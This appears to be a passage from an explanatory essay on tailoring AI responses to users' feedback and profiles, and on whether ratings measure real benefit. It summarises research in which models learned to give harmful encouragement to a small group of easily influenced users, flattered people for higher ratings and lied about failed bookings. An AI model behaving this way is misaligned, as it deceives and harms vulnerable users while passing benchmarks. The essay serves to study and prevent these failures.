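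The profile also has to be readable. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to record what it knows about each user in at most 2,048 tokens of text, which a user could inspect and edit. On their benchmark, this model chose the right answer 55% of the time, compared with 46% for the chat version of GPT-5, which read the whole conversation history. Readability doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least on simulated users. A learned user embedding is harder to correct, because a user can't tell what its numbers mean.

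Even a readable profile can't show everything that influences an answer. In Yan and colleagues' study, film recommendations changed because of cues in the current conversation, without any stored profile. A user could delete every memory and still get different recommendations after using slang. Each user sees only one version of the answer, so the developer has to compare answers with and without the cue to find such effects.

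## Does user feedback measure what tailoring should improve?

The guarantees for learned policies all concern the outcome recorded in the data. If that outcome is a rating, low regret means that users will rate the responses almost as highly as possible, whether or not the responses help them.

The effect of style B over style A on a group's ratings has two parts:

effect on ratings = effect on benefit + bias

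The bias is how much more the ratings overstate the benefit of style B than of style A. The learned policy picks the wrong style if the bias has the opposite sign to the true difference in benefit between B and A and is larger in magnitude.

In the two-style example, the majority rates B 0.10 below A. Suppose B helps these users more, raising their scores on a test a week later by 0.05 compared with A, so the bias is −0.15. With enough ratings, the learner will give A to all of them. Each will then score 0.05 lower than they would have with B, but regret as measured by ratings will be zero. Double robustness can't remove this bias, because it corrects only for who received which response.

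If all users' feedback has the same bias, it affects pooled and tailored policies alike. If the bias varies between users, tailoring can add mistakes that a pooled policy would avoid.

### A surrogate that misled doctors

A surrogate outcome is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is quicker or easier to record. A well-known medical warning about surrogates comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the trial tested whether these drugs would improve survival.

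The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, and randomised only patients for whom it did. Journal Watch (1991) gives the deaths over an average of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of death from an irregular heartbeat was 3.6 times as high with the drugs as without them (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9).

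CAST tested heart drugs on patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Selecting patients this way works very well if the goal is to reduce extra beats, but the drugs killed about five in every hundred of these patients. Extra beats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it. Similarly, satisfied users may generally be better off than dissatisfied ones, but this doesn't show that a response that raises satisfaction also makes users better off.

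According to the review of flecainide, doctors later applied CAST's result to other heart conditions without direct evidence. A surrogate such as user ratings can work for one use and fail for another, so developers need to check ratings separately for different uses, such as coding help and relationship advice.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback whose bias differs between users. They trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one experiment, 2% of the users were easily influenced and rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from background information about them, and gave them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with nearly everyone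 else. This still happened when that information did not describe them as gullible.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a system can answer honestly or flatteringly.

| Users | Share | Rating, honest | Rating, flattering | Benefit, honest | Benefit, flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 98% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Easily influenced users | 2% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

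The pooled policy with the highest average rating is honest with everyone, because the 2% of users who are easily influenced are too few to outweigh the rest. The tailored policy with the highest average rating flatters that 2%, which raises it from 0.696 to 0.702. The average benefit falls only from 0.700 to 0.694, but each easily influenced user loses 0.30 in benefit.

The ratings contain a crossing effect, and the policy acts on it in a statistically correct way. The policy even passes an audit that requires every group to rate the responses it receives at least as highly as those from the pooled policy. Maximising the worst group's rating doesn't help either. If the system couldn't tell the groups apart, that objective would mean flattering half of all users.

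Average metrics are unlikely to reveal the harm. Even if a developer could measure benefit directly, detecting a fall of 0.006 with the usual 80% power would take about 92,000 users per policy. A test based on ratings would show either a slight improvement or no detectable change.

Standard benchmarks can miss the problem because their prompts lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with users of whom 2% were easily influenced scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity tests as before training. Mixing safety data into training improved models' benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total.

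The researchers chose situations in which they expected harmful behaviour, and they instructed the simulated users to reward it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of users who reward harm, but not how many real users would do so.

### Evidence from real users

Later studies with real feedback have tested parts of this mechanism, but not all of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Meta's chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users leave on about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts because users who left more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. The same kind of correlation misled doctors before CAST, and users who have become dependent on a chatbot also keep using it.

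In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship.

This version also asked about half as many follow-up questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes another production system, reports that users tend to reward the final answer but not an early clarifying question, which probably explains the drop. A system trained on thumbs-up ratings may therefore learn not to ask users which style they want, although asking is often the best way to tailor a response. The developers judged models of user reactions unsuitable for direct training and used them only as an additional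 score for ranking candidate responses.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The update combined several changes, so the feedback data may be only part of the cause.

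These cases and most of the findings on sycophancy in PRISM-X concern one policy for everyone. The more important question for tailoring is whether ratings are more misleading for some users than for others. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

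Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs had above-average ratings. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the model's words or moral judgements in ways they often regretted. Users may therefore rate harmful conversations highly unless they notice the harm. This evidence is only observational, and the same users might have rated a safer reply even higher.

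An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives more direct evidence that ratings and consequences can diverge. People considered a conflict with someone else and an AI's reply to it. They rated sycophantic replies 0.63 points higher for quality, but were 1.34 points less willing to repair the relationship afterwards. Whether this reduced willingness harmed them depends on who was in the wrong.

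Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found some evidence that the bias towards agreement varies between users. In three large human preference datasets, people favoured the more agreeable response only slightly, and often when agreement was appropriate. The preference was stronger in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. A policy that learns to recognise such users could learn to correct them less.

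In their tests, user profiles also increased sycophancy without further training, as the memory systems in OP-Bench did. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Someone else's profile had little effect, which suggests the models were adapting to the particular user. The users were synthetic, though, and the researchers wrote the questions to invite agreement.

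### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two kinds of personalisation in a five-day trial of 992 people. They randomly assigned participants to a model with no personal information, one with summaries of their earlier conversations (memory), or one with a description based on a long intake survey. Each participant discussed a set topic about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day.

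Repeated use changed participants' ratings in all three groups. With each session, their sense of closeness to the model rose by 0.19 standard deviations, its perceived competence by 0.15 and its perceived usefulness by 0.12. Participants noticed that the personalised models knew more about them, but personalisation had no clear effect on these ratings, on how much they regretted sharing information, or on how many impossible suggestions they accepted from an AI in a final task.

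The table gives the main exceptions, in standard deviations relative to the group without personalisation.

| Outcome | Memory | Intake survey |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take the advice, first session | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable, after the study | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| Plausible AI suggestions accepted in the final task | +0.17 | No clear difference |
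| Extra growth per session in personal details shared | +0.08 | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking experts for advice, relative to comfort asking a chatbot | No clear difference | +0.29 |

Personal information probably did not cause the result in the first row. In the first session, the memory model had an instruction to personalise but no earlier conversations to use. Its advice was still almost as unwelcome as the survey model's. The survey group caught up over the following days.

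The memory group shared more personal details but did not report more intimate conversations. A developer who only asked users how much they had disclosed would have missed this.

Only the last row reports an analysis that was planned in advance and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants in the other two groups became less comfortable asking people for advice, while those in the survey group remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The other rows come from exploratory analyses without that correction, so some results may be due to chance.

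The trial is reassuring about the average effect of adding personal information to a prompt for a week. It provides little evidence about targeted manipulation, because nobody trained the models on participants' feedback. If tailoring had harmed 2% of a group, or six or seven of its roughly 330 people, by a full standard deviation, the group average would have moved by only 0.02 standard deviations. The models also used only what participants had told them and had no instruction to infer more. The researchers did not measure whether the advice improved anyone's relationships.

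### Better outcomes than an immediate rating

One remedy is to ask for feedback after the user has seen the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on feedback from a simulated customer. For one version, the customer gave feedback straight after the conversation, while for the other, the customer first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the required resolution. The researchers then tested both versions with 200 real people.

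| Measure | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted purchases, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings could not show whether a chatbot had helped its customers or misled them. The remedy works because a response can raise a customer's expectations of a television but can't change how the television performs.

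The consequences of relationship advice are harder to check than a product's features, because they may take months to appear and have many other causes. Developers also lose track of users who leave. Many developers will therefore have delayed outcomes for only a sample of users, but this may be enough to check whether ratings favour the right response in a particular group. In the flattery example, the benefit to easily influenced users differs by 0.30 between the two responses, and detecting this difference takes only about 80 of these users. However, the developer has to know which users to look at, and the model may have learned to distinguish them before the developer does. It would also be hard to justify flattering vulnerable people at random to measure the harm.

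A second option is to ask users for a considered judgement, for example by showing them a tailored and an untailored answer a week later and asking which they would rather have received. Akbulut and colleagues use the term "reflective endorsement" for a similar idea about personal information, and recommend letting users easily find and delete what they have shared. The low ratings from Claude users who regretted their actions suggest that hindsight can reveal some harms. But Sharma and colleagues also found that most users who had acted on false beliefs still held them, so asking these users again would confirm the mistake.

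Fixed limits that no user type can switch off, like those in Gârbacea's bounded personalisation, don't depend on the user's judgement. A developer could rule out encouraging self-harm however a user would rate it. This is safer than adding a benefit score to the rating. In the flattery example, flattering the 2% still gets the higher combined score if benefit has less weight than ratings, but a minimum benefit of 0.60 for every type rules it out. Han and colleagues suggest a similar change for hearts, which would count only for replies that already score well for helpfulness.

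Such limits work only against harms that someone can detect. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the results were mixed. In one setting, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began to discourage users from booking at all. A limit on the information the model receives about the user may be easier to enforce. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile when a question calls for factual correction.

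### Who decides what is good for users?

All of these remedies give the developer some power to decide what counts as a benefit. A developer who trains a tutor to improve test scores overrules users who want to finish their homework quickly. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI which replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering that user, even when the aim is to help. The manipulation experiment gives this argument some support. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

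Going back to immediate ratings would not remove the developer's influence, because the developer would still choose when to ask, and asking after a minute instead of a month can favour flattery. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI accepted that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to weight long-term satisfaction much more heavily and give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

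The objection is strongest where people reasonably want different things. An adult who wants only the answer should be able to turn off the step-by-step explanation, even if they would learn more with it. The objection is much weaker for factual accuracy, because hardly anyone who asks about a safe dose of a medicine wants a wrong answer that agrees with them.
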